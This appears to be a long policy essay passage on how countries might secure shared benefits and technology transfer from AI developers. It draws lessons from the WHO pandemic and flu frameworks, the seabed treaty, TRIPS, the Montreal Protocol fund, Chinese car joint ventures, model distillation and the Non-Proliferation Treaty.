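WHO's members tried to extend the bargain to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted on 20 May 2025. Under Article 12, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of the pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests it makes, as it makes them. The manufacturer would donate at least 10 per cent of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices.

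These percentages do not yet apply to anyone. Governments left the details, including how companies join and what they pay each year, to an annex on access to pathogens. Countries cannot sign the agreement until governments adopt that annex. Governments missed their May 2026 deadline and, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), now aim to put the annex before the World Health Assembly in May 2027. The agreement would then need ratification by 60 countries to enter into force.

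Negotiators of the WHO pandemic agreement were fairly hopeful in November 2026. After two weeks of talks in Geneva, Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*). But in September, negotiators had still been discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and whether to leave out influenza (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

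They were also considering which sequence databases WHO should recognise. Many developing countries want users to register and accept the terms before they can download anything. Many scientists and richer countries prefer open databases, because registration may delay researchers by days at the start of an outbreak. Both positions are reasonable, but if anyone can download a sequence anonymously, a manufacturer can use it without joining the scheme, and the promise of 20 per cent will depend on goodwill.

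### Why flu companies paid

| Arrangement | Agreed before there were profits? | Did contributors hold something the payers needed? | Binding on the payers? | Did the richest states join? | Delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed, 1982 and 1994 | Yes | Only a secure legal title | Yes, for members' companies | Most did after 1994, but not the United States | No royalties; some training |
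| Biodiversity convention and Nagoya Protocol | No | Yes for living samples | Yes, where a national law or contract exists | Most, but not the United States | Scattered payments; no total known |
| Cali Fund | No | No, since the data is already public | No | Most, but not the United States | $7,085 |
| Flu framework | Before a pandemic, though companies already sold flu vaccine | Yes, a steady supply of new viruses | Yes, by contract | Yes, until the United States left WHO in January 2026 | About $28 million a year; claims on future vaccine |
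| Pandemic Agreement | Before the next pandemic | Partly, since sequences may stay open | Planned, by contract | Not the United States | Nothing yet |

People who want AI companies to commit now to sharing future profits often argue that it is easier to give up money you do not yet have. The 1982 seabed treaty is the clearest test of this argument, and the result is discouraging. No company had yet earned anything from the nodules, but the countries with mining firms could already see what the rules might cost them. When the metals became attractive again, the United States started issuing its own licences. Early agreement may still help. The Cali Fund was set up after companies had built profitable businesses on free data, and they now see its 0.1 per cent contribution as a new tax.

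The flu framework differs most clearly from the others in what contributors could withhold. Flu changes constantly, so samples soon go out of date. A company that stopped cooperating with the network would risk not having the next dangerous strain when its rivals did, whereas a company that ignores the Cali Fund loses nothing. Indonesia had also shown that a country might stop sharing.

The size of the payments may be part of the explanation, since smaller sums are easier to give. A drug company with $40 billion in revenue would owe the Cali Fund $40 million a year, more than all the flu companies together pay WHO. Five arrangements are also too few to separate one cause from another with much confidence, especially when one of them concerns an industry that does not yet exist.

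Legal force matters, but it was not enough to make the seabed regime succeed, because treaties bind only the states that join them. The flu contracts avoid this problem by binding companies directly. A company's contract with WHO does not depend on whether its government is a member, so the US withdrawal in January 2026 should not by itself cancel any company's commitments. This matters for AI because a treaty that needed US Senate approval might wait as long as the Law of the Sea has.

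### What could countries withhold from AI developers?

Countries that are already rich have the most leverage over AI developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that many steps in making AI chips each depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas controlled nuclear goods have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. The chip companies are in places like the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States. Most other countries would have to bargain with data, customers, minerals or electricity.

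Data that is already online is worth little in a negotiation. A developer that has copied a country's newspapers no longer needs its permission, and would lose little if the country closed its websites. New data is worth more, particularly if nobody has published it. Hospitals have records that link X-rays to patients' eventual diagnoses, and radio stations have years of recorded speech in languages that barely appear on the web. A health ministry could keep the records on its own machines and let a developer train there under contract, as long as patients had agreed. The developer would keep whatever its model learned, so the ministry would need to settle the terms before training began.

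A country can also deny a developer access to its market. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India might use its position as OpenAI's second-largest market to demand better terms for poorer countries. Countries with smaller markets have much less leverage. Suppose five million people in a group of African countries each pay $60 a year for an AI service, and the company keeps a fifth of the $300 million, or $60 million, as profit. If the governments asked for more than that each year, the company would do better to leave, unless it expected the market to grow or feared that a Chinese rival would take its place.

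A ban would also hurt the nurses and shopkeepers who use the service. The threat of a ban is more credible when these users have an acceptable alternative, so a decent open-weight model may improve a government's bargaining position even if few people use it.

Large markets acting together might bind companies whose governments refuse to join a benefit-sharing scheme. Countries already put pressure on illegal fishing fleets by controlling access to their ports and markets, and Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, proposes treating unregulated seabed mining the same way. India, Brazil and the European Union could similarly require AI companies to contribute to a common fund as a condition of doing business with them. They would have to stay united, since the United States would probably object and could offer any one of them a better deal for leaving.

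Unlike data, minerals cannot be copied. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that many electronic and military products need. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on rare earth exports, then suspended them a month later in a trade truce under which the United States suspended some of its own export restrictions. This is an unusually clear case of successful leverage, but very few countries have a position like China's.

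The price of cobalt more than doubled in 2025 after the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's supply, halted exports and then limited them, but the restrictions brought the country nothing related to AI. Cobalt goes mainly into batteries, and an AI company may be five or six suppliers away from the mine. Buyers also look for other sources when a producer restricts supply. The seabed nodules that Malta wanted to share contain cobalt, nickel and copper, so American mining in the Pacific could weaken the bargaining position of some of the countries that Part XI was meant to help.

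Electricity is harder to move than metal, and Belfield expects that training a leading model by 2030 could take 5 gigawatts, about as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce. Countries with spare hydropower or gas therefore have something to offer, though a developer choosing among ten possible sites can make them compete. The host has more bargaining power once the company has installed its chips, but the company knows this and will ask for guarantees first. A host would therefore do best to put its share in the original contract. If it reserved 2 per cent of a 500-megawatt data centre for its own universities and hospitals, they would have 10 megawatts, enough to run several thousand advanced chips.

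For countries without rare metals or spare power, the flu contracts are probably the best model. Suppose twenty health ministries pool new, consented hospital records every year. A developer may train on each year's records only after it signs a contract to provide the resulting model free to public hospitals in all twenty countries and to pay a yearly fee. If it stops paying, it gets no more records, and its model slowly falls behind on new diseases and treatments. Alternatives would limit the price, because the developer might buy similar records from a private hospital chain or generate artificial ones. If those cost $20 million a year and worked as well, the ministries could expect the fee and the cost of the free service to total at most $20 million a year.

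## When has technology transfer worked?

The twenty health ministries would get a free model under their contract, but they would be no closer to building one. Technology transfer is supposed to give them that ability. Nobody ever tested the seabed treaty's duty to sell mining technology, so the evidence comes from other industries, including refrigerators, wind farms, cars and vaccines. It suggests that transfer works when the people with the know-how gain by teaching it, and when the learners already know a good deal.

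### Why blueprints are rarely enough

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. The physicists were experts and could read the design in published articles, yet Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from the articles alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from people who already had one running, through visits, phone calls or a new colleague. In one case the length of an electrical lead mattered, but nobody had written that down.

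Such knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but have not put it into words, sometimes because they don't know they have it. Patents leave much of it out. They have to describe an invention clearly enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, but a manufacturer also needs to know which suppliers are reliable, what usually goes wrong, and how to keep quality consistent over thousands of units. *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?* (Moon, 2008) adopts a list in which designs and blueprints are only one of four ways technology moves, alongside equipment, human skills, and the working links between companies that produce things together.

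A recipient also needs the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use a technology, which together are called its absorptive capacity. The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who popularised the term in 1990, argued that a company's ability to use outside knowledge depends on what it already knows, and that it builds this ability partly by doing its own research. Indian drug companies, for example, can turn a licence for an HIV medicine into cheap pills because they have made generic drugs for decades. The same licence would be nearly useless in a country without a drug industry. This makes it harder to help the poorest countries through technology transfer, because they are usually the least able to use the technology they receive.

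### A promise to the poorest countries

Many developing countries saw technology transfer as their return for accepting TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Under Article 66.2, developed countries "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions" to encourage transfer to the least developed countries, a UN category that covered 50 states when Moon wrote. The aim is to help them create "a sound and viable technological base". Article 66.2 is legally binding, unlike the UN code of conduct that failed in the 1980s.

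The agreement took effect in 1995, but rich countries began to report on Article 66.2 only after Haiti asked about it in 1998. Moon read every report they filed from 1999 to 2007, 830 pages in all, and found 292 separate programmes. Only 90 targeted least developed members of the trade organisation. Of those 90, 64 involved any technology transfer, or 22 per cent of all 292 programmes.

Moon counted generously, including scholarships and support for primary schools, but many of the reported programmes still had little to do with Article 66.2. Spain reported giving a database of Spanish-language patents to Latin American countries that were not among the least developed. Ireland said it wasn't involved in technology transfer, but that its aid for basic needs helped countries use technology transferred by others. Only Sweden attributed a particular programme to Article 66.2.

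Governments wrote these reports about themselves, so they had an incentive to include as much as they could. The figures also count programmes rather than technology received, and Moon could not tell what rich countries would have done without the article. In a 2011 update, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs*, Moon again found little evidence of significant incentives beyond business as usual. Third World Network reports that in 2026 Nepal, speaking for the least developed countries, was still asking for Article 66.2 to take effect.

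The duty is easy to satisfy on paper because TRIPS doesn't define technology transfer or specify how much is enough. It also falls on governments, while companies own most of the technology. A German machine maker that sees no customers in Chad won't train Chadian engineers just because its government has a treaty obligation, so somebody would have to pay the company to do it.

### Paying for the extra cost

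In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries had done little to cause the damage, and China and India stayed out at first. They joined after governments agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of giving up the chemicals.

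Suppose a refrigerator factory in Egypt needs $800,000 worth of new pumps, leak detectors and training to change its coolant, and also wants to spend $2 million on a bigger production line. The fund would pay the $800,000, because the factory would not have that cost if it kept its old coolant, but the owner would have to pay for the expansion. Donors therefore know what their money pays for, and the factory doesn't lose money by cooperating.

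The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the fund had approved $4.49 billion by 2025 and paid out $3.9 billion of that. By June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, at an average of a little over $400,000 each, and 86 per cent of them were complete. Developing countries have stopped using CFCs entirely, and countries worldwide have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The Ozone Secretariat reported that countries agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund's next three years. About half of that is unspent money from earlier years.

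Funding was only part of the reason for this success. The protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and once a government had banned CFCs, its refrigerator makers had to buy a substitute. Chemical companies were happy to sell substitutes but less keen to create competitors, and some Indian and South Korean firms that wanted to make the new coolants themselves complained of very high licence fees or refusals. Most of the fund's projects also required only a small change from recipients, because companies that already made refrigerators just had to learn to use a different coolant.

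The fund's spending depended on how much of the chemicals countries used, rather than how poor they were. Countries that used very little received about 8 per cent of the approved money. Many factories that switched from CFCs to HFCs need to switch again because HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and under rules described by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, they can claim the cost of the second switch. A fund for AI would face this problem much more often, because the technology changes within months.

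Climate negotiators tried paying for results without requiring technology transfer. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a project that cut emissions in a developing country, such as an Indian wind farm, earned credits that it could sell to companies and governments in rich countries. The UN climate secretariat's *The Contribution of the Clean Development Mechanism under the Kyoto Protocol* (2010) examined the plans of 4,984 projects and found that 30 per cent involved technology transfer. Another 24 per cent did not specify, but a survey suggested that about 60 per cent of those did involve transfer, so the true share may have been 44 per cent. *Technology transfer in the CDM*, which covers 3,949 projects registered by March 2012, puts the share at 39 per cent or more.

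These shares depend on a loose definition of technology transfer. Most project developers counted any equipment or knowledge that was new to the country, so a wind farm with imported turbines could qualify even if the supplier's staff did all the difficult work. Another UNFCCC analysis found that 56 per cent of the projects with transfer claimed both equipment and knowledge, while 32 per cent claimed only equipment. Most of the equipment-only projects would not count as transfer under the draft UN code, which excluded the mere sale of goods.

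*The Clean Development Mechanism and the International Diffusion of Technologies* (Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière, 2008) studied 644 registered projects and found that transfer was 50 per cent more likely when the project belonged to a subsidiary of a company from an industrialised country. A parent company loses little by teaching a firm it owns. The UNCTAD negotiators had argued over this kind of transfer because the knowledge may never leave the multinational.

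A low rate of technology transfer can mean that a country no longer needs it. In *Technology transfer by CDM projects* (2009), the same three economists compared the largest host countries and found transfer in 68 per cent of projects in Mexico, 59 per cent in China, 40 per cent in Brazil and only 12 per cent in India. They thought India's rate might be low because India was good at spreading technology it already had. Among Chinese projects that reported whether they involved transfer, the share that did fell from over 90 per cent in 2004 and 2005 to 14 per cent in 2009 and 2010. The climate secretariat takes this as a sign that local suppliers had learned to do the work. That is plausible, though the project plans don't show whether those suppliers learned it from earlier projects.

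### How Chinese carmakers learned

China required foreign companies to share their knowledge to enter its market. From the 1980s, a foreign carmaker could build cars there only in a joint venture with a Chinese partner. The partners learned little in the early years because workers mostly assembled imported kits. In 1994, the government banned the kits, required research centres and local parts, and capped foreign ownership at 50 per cent.

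*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) examines what this achieved, using records of faults and drivers' ratings for nearly all car models made in China from 2001 to 2014. Fault rates in Chinese cars fell by more than 75 per cent in this period, but the whole industry was improving, so the economists needed a way to isolate the effect of a joint venture.

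Bai and colleagues looked at what each foreign partner was good at. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese company Brilliance made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's with First Auto Works made cars that used little fuel. If knowledge passed between partners, the cars Brilliance designed on its own should have had unusually good engines for their overall quality, and First Auto Works' own cars should have been unusually economical. They found this pattern. When a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese cars did.

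The effect is modest, explaining 8.3 per cent of the improvement in the partners' own cars. If a partner had cut its faults from 400 to 100 per hundred cars, about 25 of the 300 fewer faults would be due to the joint venture. The figure excludes whatever companies without a foreign partner also learned from having foreign factories in the country, so it measures the benefit of the compulsory partnership, not of foreign know-how as a whole.

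Patents played almost no part, since the joint ventures transferred very few. The knowledge seems to have travelled with workers who changed jobs and through suppliers who sold parts to both companies. It also built up gradually as the joint ventures made more cars. This fits what Collins saw in the laser laboratories. A government that wanted to copy the policy would benefit from making it easy for engineers to change employers, but it would also need something like China's car market, which became the largest in the world in 2009. Foreign carmakers disliked the terms but accepted them because they wanted to sell cars there. The policy also caused political friction with the United States, which cited forced technology transfer when it put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods in 2018.

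### A vaccine without its makers

In June 2021 WHO announced a hub in South Africa to teach manufacturers from poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines, the kind that Moderna and Pfizer sold against Covid. Both companies declined to teach the hub their methods. Moderna had promised not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, so patent law was not the main obstacle.

Scientists at Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, worked instead from published research and the genetic sequence of Moderna's vaccine, which researchers at Stanford had put online. With help from colleagues at the University of the Witwatersrand, they had made a comparable vaccine in the laboratory by early 2022. The hub then succeeded in teaching its process to companies in more than a dozen other countries, without any help from the original makers.

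The hub at Afrigen, in South Africa, came too late to be a source of Covid vaccine, and demand was falling by then. Afrigen's scientists were good enough to work out much of the process without Moderna's help, but going from a laboratory batch to a factory that makes millions of doses to a regulator's satisfaction takes much more work. Moderna's engineers could have saved the hub months. Another South African company, Aspen, had a willing partner in Johnson & Johnson, which licensed its Covid vaccine to Aspen. Aspen had the factory and staff to make the vaccine, but it couldn't make use of the licence because no orders came.

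The successful cases tend to share four conditions, which matter to different degrees: payment, someone willing to share the know-how, trained people and a market. Skilled recipients can sometimes work out the technology without a willing teacher, but this takes longer. A fund or a protected market can make a reluctant company more willing to share. Little seems to substitute for trained people, and without buyers their skills go largely unused and soon fade. Article 66.2 of the TRIPS Agreement did not reliably provide any of the four. The cases are too few and too different to prove that these conditions explain the successes, and none involves a technology that changes as fast as AI.

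### Which parts of AI can a country copy?

Unlike a car or a vaccine, a finished AI model is a file, and anyone with enough storage can copy its weights exactly at almost no cost. Most of what a developer needs to produce the next model is harder to transfer.

| Layer | Cost of copying | What remains tacit | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Almost nothing | How the developer arrived at them | Permission, for closed models |
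| Training code and methods | Almost nothing for the code | Choosing settings and rescuing a run that is failing | People who have trained large models |
| Data | Little beyond storage | What to keep, clean and combine | Private records and expert-written material |
| Chips | Very high, since copying them requires a chip factory | Most of the manufacturing process | Both the chips and the factories |
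| Data-centre operation | Little for manuals, a great deal for buildings | Keeping thousands of chips working together | Electricity and experienced operators |
| Skilled staff | Years of training for each person | Much of what they know | The people themselves |

An open-weight release therefore gives a country a model but little of the ability to build the next one. Local engineers can run the model, study it and retrain it for their own languages, so some technology has been transferred by the narrow definition. But they still wouldn't know how its makers chose the data, which experiments had failed or why they stopped training when they did. Some developers release more, such as the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its OLMo models with the training data, the code and saved copies from different stages of training. OLMo may be more useful to a university that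 wants to learn how to build models than a stronger model released only as weights.

Even full documentation leaves out the skill of keeping a large training run going. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Over 54 days the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Meta's engineers still kept the run making progress more than 90 per cent of the time. A team that had never run such a cluster would probably lose far more time, and at this scale a lost week costs millions of dollars.

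Chipmaking is the hardest part of AI to transfer, regardless of export policy. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, has been building factories in Arizona, for which the US government awarded it $6.6 billion. It had customers waiting, sent American recruits to Taiwan for training and brought Taiwanese technicians over, but in 2023 it still delayed the start of production, citing a shortage of skilled workers. If TSMC found it this hard to transfer its methods to its own subsidiary in a rich country, a poor country has little prospect of making advanced chips soon and should plan to buy or rent them.

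Patent pools, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends for AI, worked for medicines because generic drug makers already knew how to make pills and mainly lacked permission. In AI, lack of permission seldom stops developers from using a technique. The basic design of today's language models has been public since 2017, and companies protect newer methods mostly by keeping them secret. A patent pool would do no harm, but it would not give developers access to those secrets. Paying experienced engineers to spend two years at an African university would probably transfer more know-how.

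Companies' reasons to teach also differ between layers. A company that sells chips wants customers who can run a data centre, and a cloud provider needs local technicians for its own operations. But a frontier developer gains almost nothing by teaching a possible competitor how to train a large model. So poor countries can expect willing help with operating data centres and adapting existing models, which are also the skills most of them can use first, and much less help with building new models.

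A government can improve on this a little by negotiating. Suppose a foreign company wants to build a 500-megawatt data centre in a country with cheap hydropower. The government could require local engineers to hold half of the technical jobs within five years, including fault-finding and repair, and forbid contracts that stop them from moving to local firms. If the site employed 200 engineers, half of them local, and a tenth of the local engineers left each year, about ten a year would take their experience elsewhere in the economy. The company might accept these terms to get the cheap electricity. If the government also asked for its training methods, the company would probably build somewhere else.

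### Learning from a rival's answers

Developers can also get some of a model's abilities without its owner's consent. In distillation, they send a strong model many questions and train their own model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own systems to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026 several American developers accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a large scale, through numerous accounts that hid who was asking.

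At $18 for a million input tokens plus a million output tokens, asking a model a million questions for distillation, with 500 tokens in each direction, would cost $9,000, compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model. The copier still has to pay for its own base model, chips and engineers, so distillation mostly helps companies that are already capable and is not a short cut for a country that has none of these.

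Outsiders can't easily judge the accusations. The web contains so much chatbot-written text that a new model can come to resemble another without anyone intending it. The law is also unsettled. Providers' terms usually forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competitor, but US copyright does not protect text written by a machine alone. Many writers also feel that AI companies are in a weak position to complain, because they trained on other people's work without asking.

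Distillation gives the copier less than older kinds of unauthorised transfer did. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America although Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating. American merchants already had spinning machines of the English type but could not make them work well. Slater had the skill to do so, and he went on to build more mills. A company that distils a rival's model gets many of its answers, along with some of its mistakes, but not the experience of the people who built it. When the rival releases something better, the copier has to distil again unless its engineers have learned enough in the meantime to make advances of their own, as those at some Chinese developers clearly have.

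The disputes could make access worse for people who aren't involved in them. A provider that fears copying may check customers' identities more strictly, limit how much they can ask, or refuse service to whole countries. A small software firm in Lagos may find the identity checks harder to pass than a large company with lawyers would. Providers could instead permit some distillation. If a company let universities use its model's answers to train small models for Hausa or Quechua, it would lose few sales, and the universities could keep the models they built.

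## What did trading nuclear technology for restraint achieve?

By 1953 the American policy of keeping atomic secrets, even from Britain, had failed to stop other countries from building bombs, much as identity checks may fail to stop distillation. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different policy, known as Atoms for Peace, to the UN General Assembly. Governments would give some of their uranium to a new international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity, especially in "the power-starved areas of the world". This would also leave those governments with less uranium for bombs.

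Countries made very little use of this fuel bank. The United States and the Soviet Union were competing for friends, and they mostly supplied reactors and training through direct deals with other governments. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, with a mandate to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody used its help for military purposes. Brown (2012), in *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"*, describes the agency's original purpose as reducing countries' incentives to seek nuclear weapons.

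### The bargain in the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this policy into an exchange. It counts as nuclear powers only the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). These five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them (Article I). All other members promise not to make or acquire such weapons (Article II) and accept IAEA inspections (Article III).

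The members without nuclear weapons get two promises in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with particular attention to developing countries. Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and disarming.

The articles depend on each other. Mexico can buy a reactor from an American company because inspectors will check what it does with the fuel. It has less need for a bomb because its neighbours have also promised not to build one. The promise to disarm is supposed to make up for the unfairness of letting five countries keep weapons the others give up.

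Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. An inspector can find out whether Mexico has moved its plutonium, but Article IV does not specify how much technology members should share, by when or at whose expense. It is as vague as the promise in TRIPS to the least developed countries. Article V also offered cheap nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals, a service nobody now wants.

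The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so the countries without nuclear weapons could have threatened to let it lapse. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely and could no longer make that threat. The nuclear powers have cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but none of the five that the treaty recognizes has disarmed.

Sharing technology may also have mattered less to the treaty's success than its text suggests. A 2015 H-Diplo/ISSF forum of historians rejects the usual story of a fair exchange as too simple, and stresses that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Many signatories were also protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, or had no realistic way to build their own.

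### Inspections and aid

Each government reports to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare these accounts with what they find, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They are looking for losses large enough to make a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. (Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and enriching uranium means raising its share.) If a plant's books show 100 kilograms of plutonium and the inspectors find 91, the government has to explain the difference.

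This works well for material that governments declare, but it worked badly in Iraq, which had joined the treaty. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) recounts that Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981, and was probably only a few years from a basic bomb when the Gulf War ended the programme. The IAEA has since asked governments to accept wider inspections under an Additional Protocol, but they can refuse. *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* (Roberts) adds that the agency has no clear order of priority among promoting nuclear power, guarding against its misuse and working on safety.

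The agency's aid is small. Its technical cooperation programme serves about 150 countries, and its main fund now seeks roughly €100 million a year, or less than €700,000 per country. Much of the help is unrelated to electricity. For example, the agency trains hospital staff to treat cancer with radiation. In Senegal, it helped to control tsetse flies, which spread disease among cattle, by releasing males sterilised by radiation. Members must pay for inspections through their dues, but their contributions to the technical cooperation fund are voluntary, a difference that developing countries have long complained about.

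Nuclear electricity has mostly gone to countries that were already rich or large. Nuclear plants still supply only about 10 per cent of the world's electricity, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*, although the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted in 1954 that power would be "too cheap to meter". South Africa has the only working nuclear power station in Africa. A plant costs billions of dollars and needs a reliable grid, and Article IV does not require anyone to pay for either.

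### India's test and the suppliers' response

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes but did not have to accept inspections. Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, describes how India also built a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, with American and European equipment and American training. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the Canadian reactor. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise. The test did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because India had never joined it.

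Canada cut off its nuclear help. The main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They worried most about reprocessing and enrichment plants, which can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Miller writes that in the 1970s the United States stopped or restricted planned sales of such plants to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. From 1978 it sold nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites, including those it had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992.

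Many developing countries saw the controls as a breach of Article IV. India had stayed outside the treaty, but the new rules also applied to countries that had joined and complied with it. The suppliers had written the rules among themselves, as CoCom's members had. They could answer that the right to peaceful technology depends on not seeking weapons, and that nothing in Article IV forces a government to sell a particular plant. The article's wording allows both readings, but the suppliers made their case harder to defend in 2008, when they exempted India from their inspection rule. India could then buy foreign reactors, as treaty members could, while keeping its nuclear weapons.

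Some later American agreements went further. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) discusses the "gold standard", under which a country that buys American nuclear technology gives up making its own fuel. The United Arab Emirates accepted these terms in 2009. It now has a large nuclear power station but must buy the fuel abroad, so it can use the technology but depends on other countries to keep it running.

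### Did peaceful help lead to weapons?

Several studies suggest that the suppliers had reason to worry. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, particularly if they faced a military threat. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists, and Fuhrmann concluded that any nuclear aid can be misused. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's aid and found a similar link for projects on the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel.

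Fuhrmann thinks nuclear help makes a weapons programme cheaper and so more tempting. Nuclear engineers learn to handle radioactive materials and control reactors. They can use these skills to make a bomb, and the supplier cannot take the training back. The Soviet Union is thought to have trained more than 300 North Korean scientists and completed a research reactor there in 1965. North Korea later secretly built a larger reactor to make plutonium. It joined the treaty in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

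But the same pattern could appear even if aid had no effect, because governments that want weapons may seek more of it. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, ten secretly want a bomb. Eight of the ten ask for and get reactors, as do 20 of the other 90. Among the ten, half of those with reactors and half of those without start weapons programmes. That is four of the 28 countries with reactors, or 14 per cent, and one of the 72 without, or 1.4 per cent. Countries that received aid are ten times as likely to start a programme, even though the aid had no effect.

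Researchers can allow for some differences between countries, such as wealth and hostile neighbours, but they cannot observe whether a country secretly wants a bomb. Bias can also make aid look safer than it is, if suppliers refuse help to the countries they suspect most.

There is some direct evidence that countries can want nuclear weapons before they build reactors. Miller finds that France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programmes before they began building power reactors. Sweden planned its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for a bomb.

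In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) published replies to Fuhrmann's article. Kroenig's own research concerns a narrower kind of help that he calls sensitive assistance, which covers bomb design, weapons-grade material, and enrichment or reprocessing plants. He found that the 12 countries that received it were more likely to acquire weapons. If most of the danger comes from this kind of help, suppliers could keep training doctors and selling ordinary reactors.

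Miller tested whether power reactors make weapons programmes more likely. He counted each country once for every year from 1954 to 2000 and recorded whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons. The numbers of programmes in this table are inferred from his percentages.

| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
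| At least one running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme. If reactors under construction also count, the risk more than doubles, but that increase depends on four programmes, including Iran's, which began while work on the country's reactor was suspended.

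After Miller allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with a reactor running or under construction had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity mattered far more, multiplying the odds by about seven. If the 40 per cent increase were real, it would raise the yearly chance of starting a programme from 0.20 to about 0.28 per cent. Thirty countries running reactors for forty years would then produce about one extra weapons programme. This effect is statistically small but might be serious for neighbouring countries. Miller acknowledges that weapons programmes are too rare for these tests to be very precise.

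Countries that already had a nuclear weapons programme were not much more likely to get the bomb if they also had a nuclear energy programme. Four of the nine with an energy programme got it (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), as did three of the eight without one.

Miller offers two reasons why reactors may not lead to bombs, even though they teach skills useful for building them. First, reactors attract attention, so US intelligence underestimated progress towards a bomb in 15 per cent of assessments of countries with a nuclear energy programme, compared with 52 per cent for countries without one. Second, reactors give suppliers something to withhold. In 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials who met to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme wanted to accept them. They expected nuclear plants to provide half of Taiwan's electricity, and the United States controlled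 the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme soon afterwards, though it also feared losing American military protection.

Hymans (2011) argues that peaceful cooperation may often have held back developing countries' ability to build weapons. One plausible reason is that foreign training also gives scientists a chance to emigrate, as it has for many Indian AI researchers.

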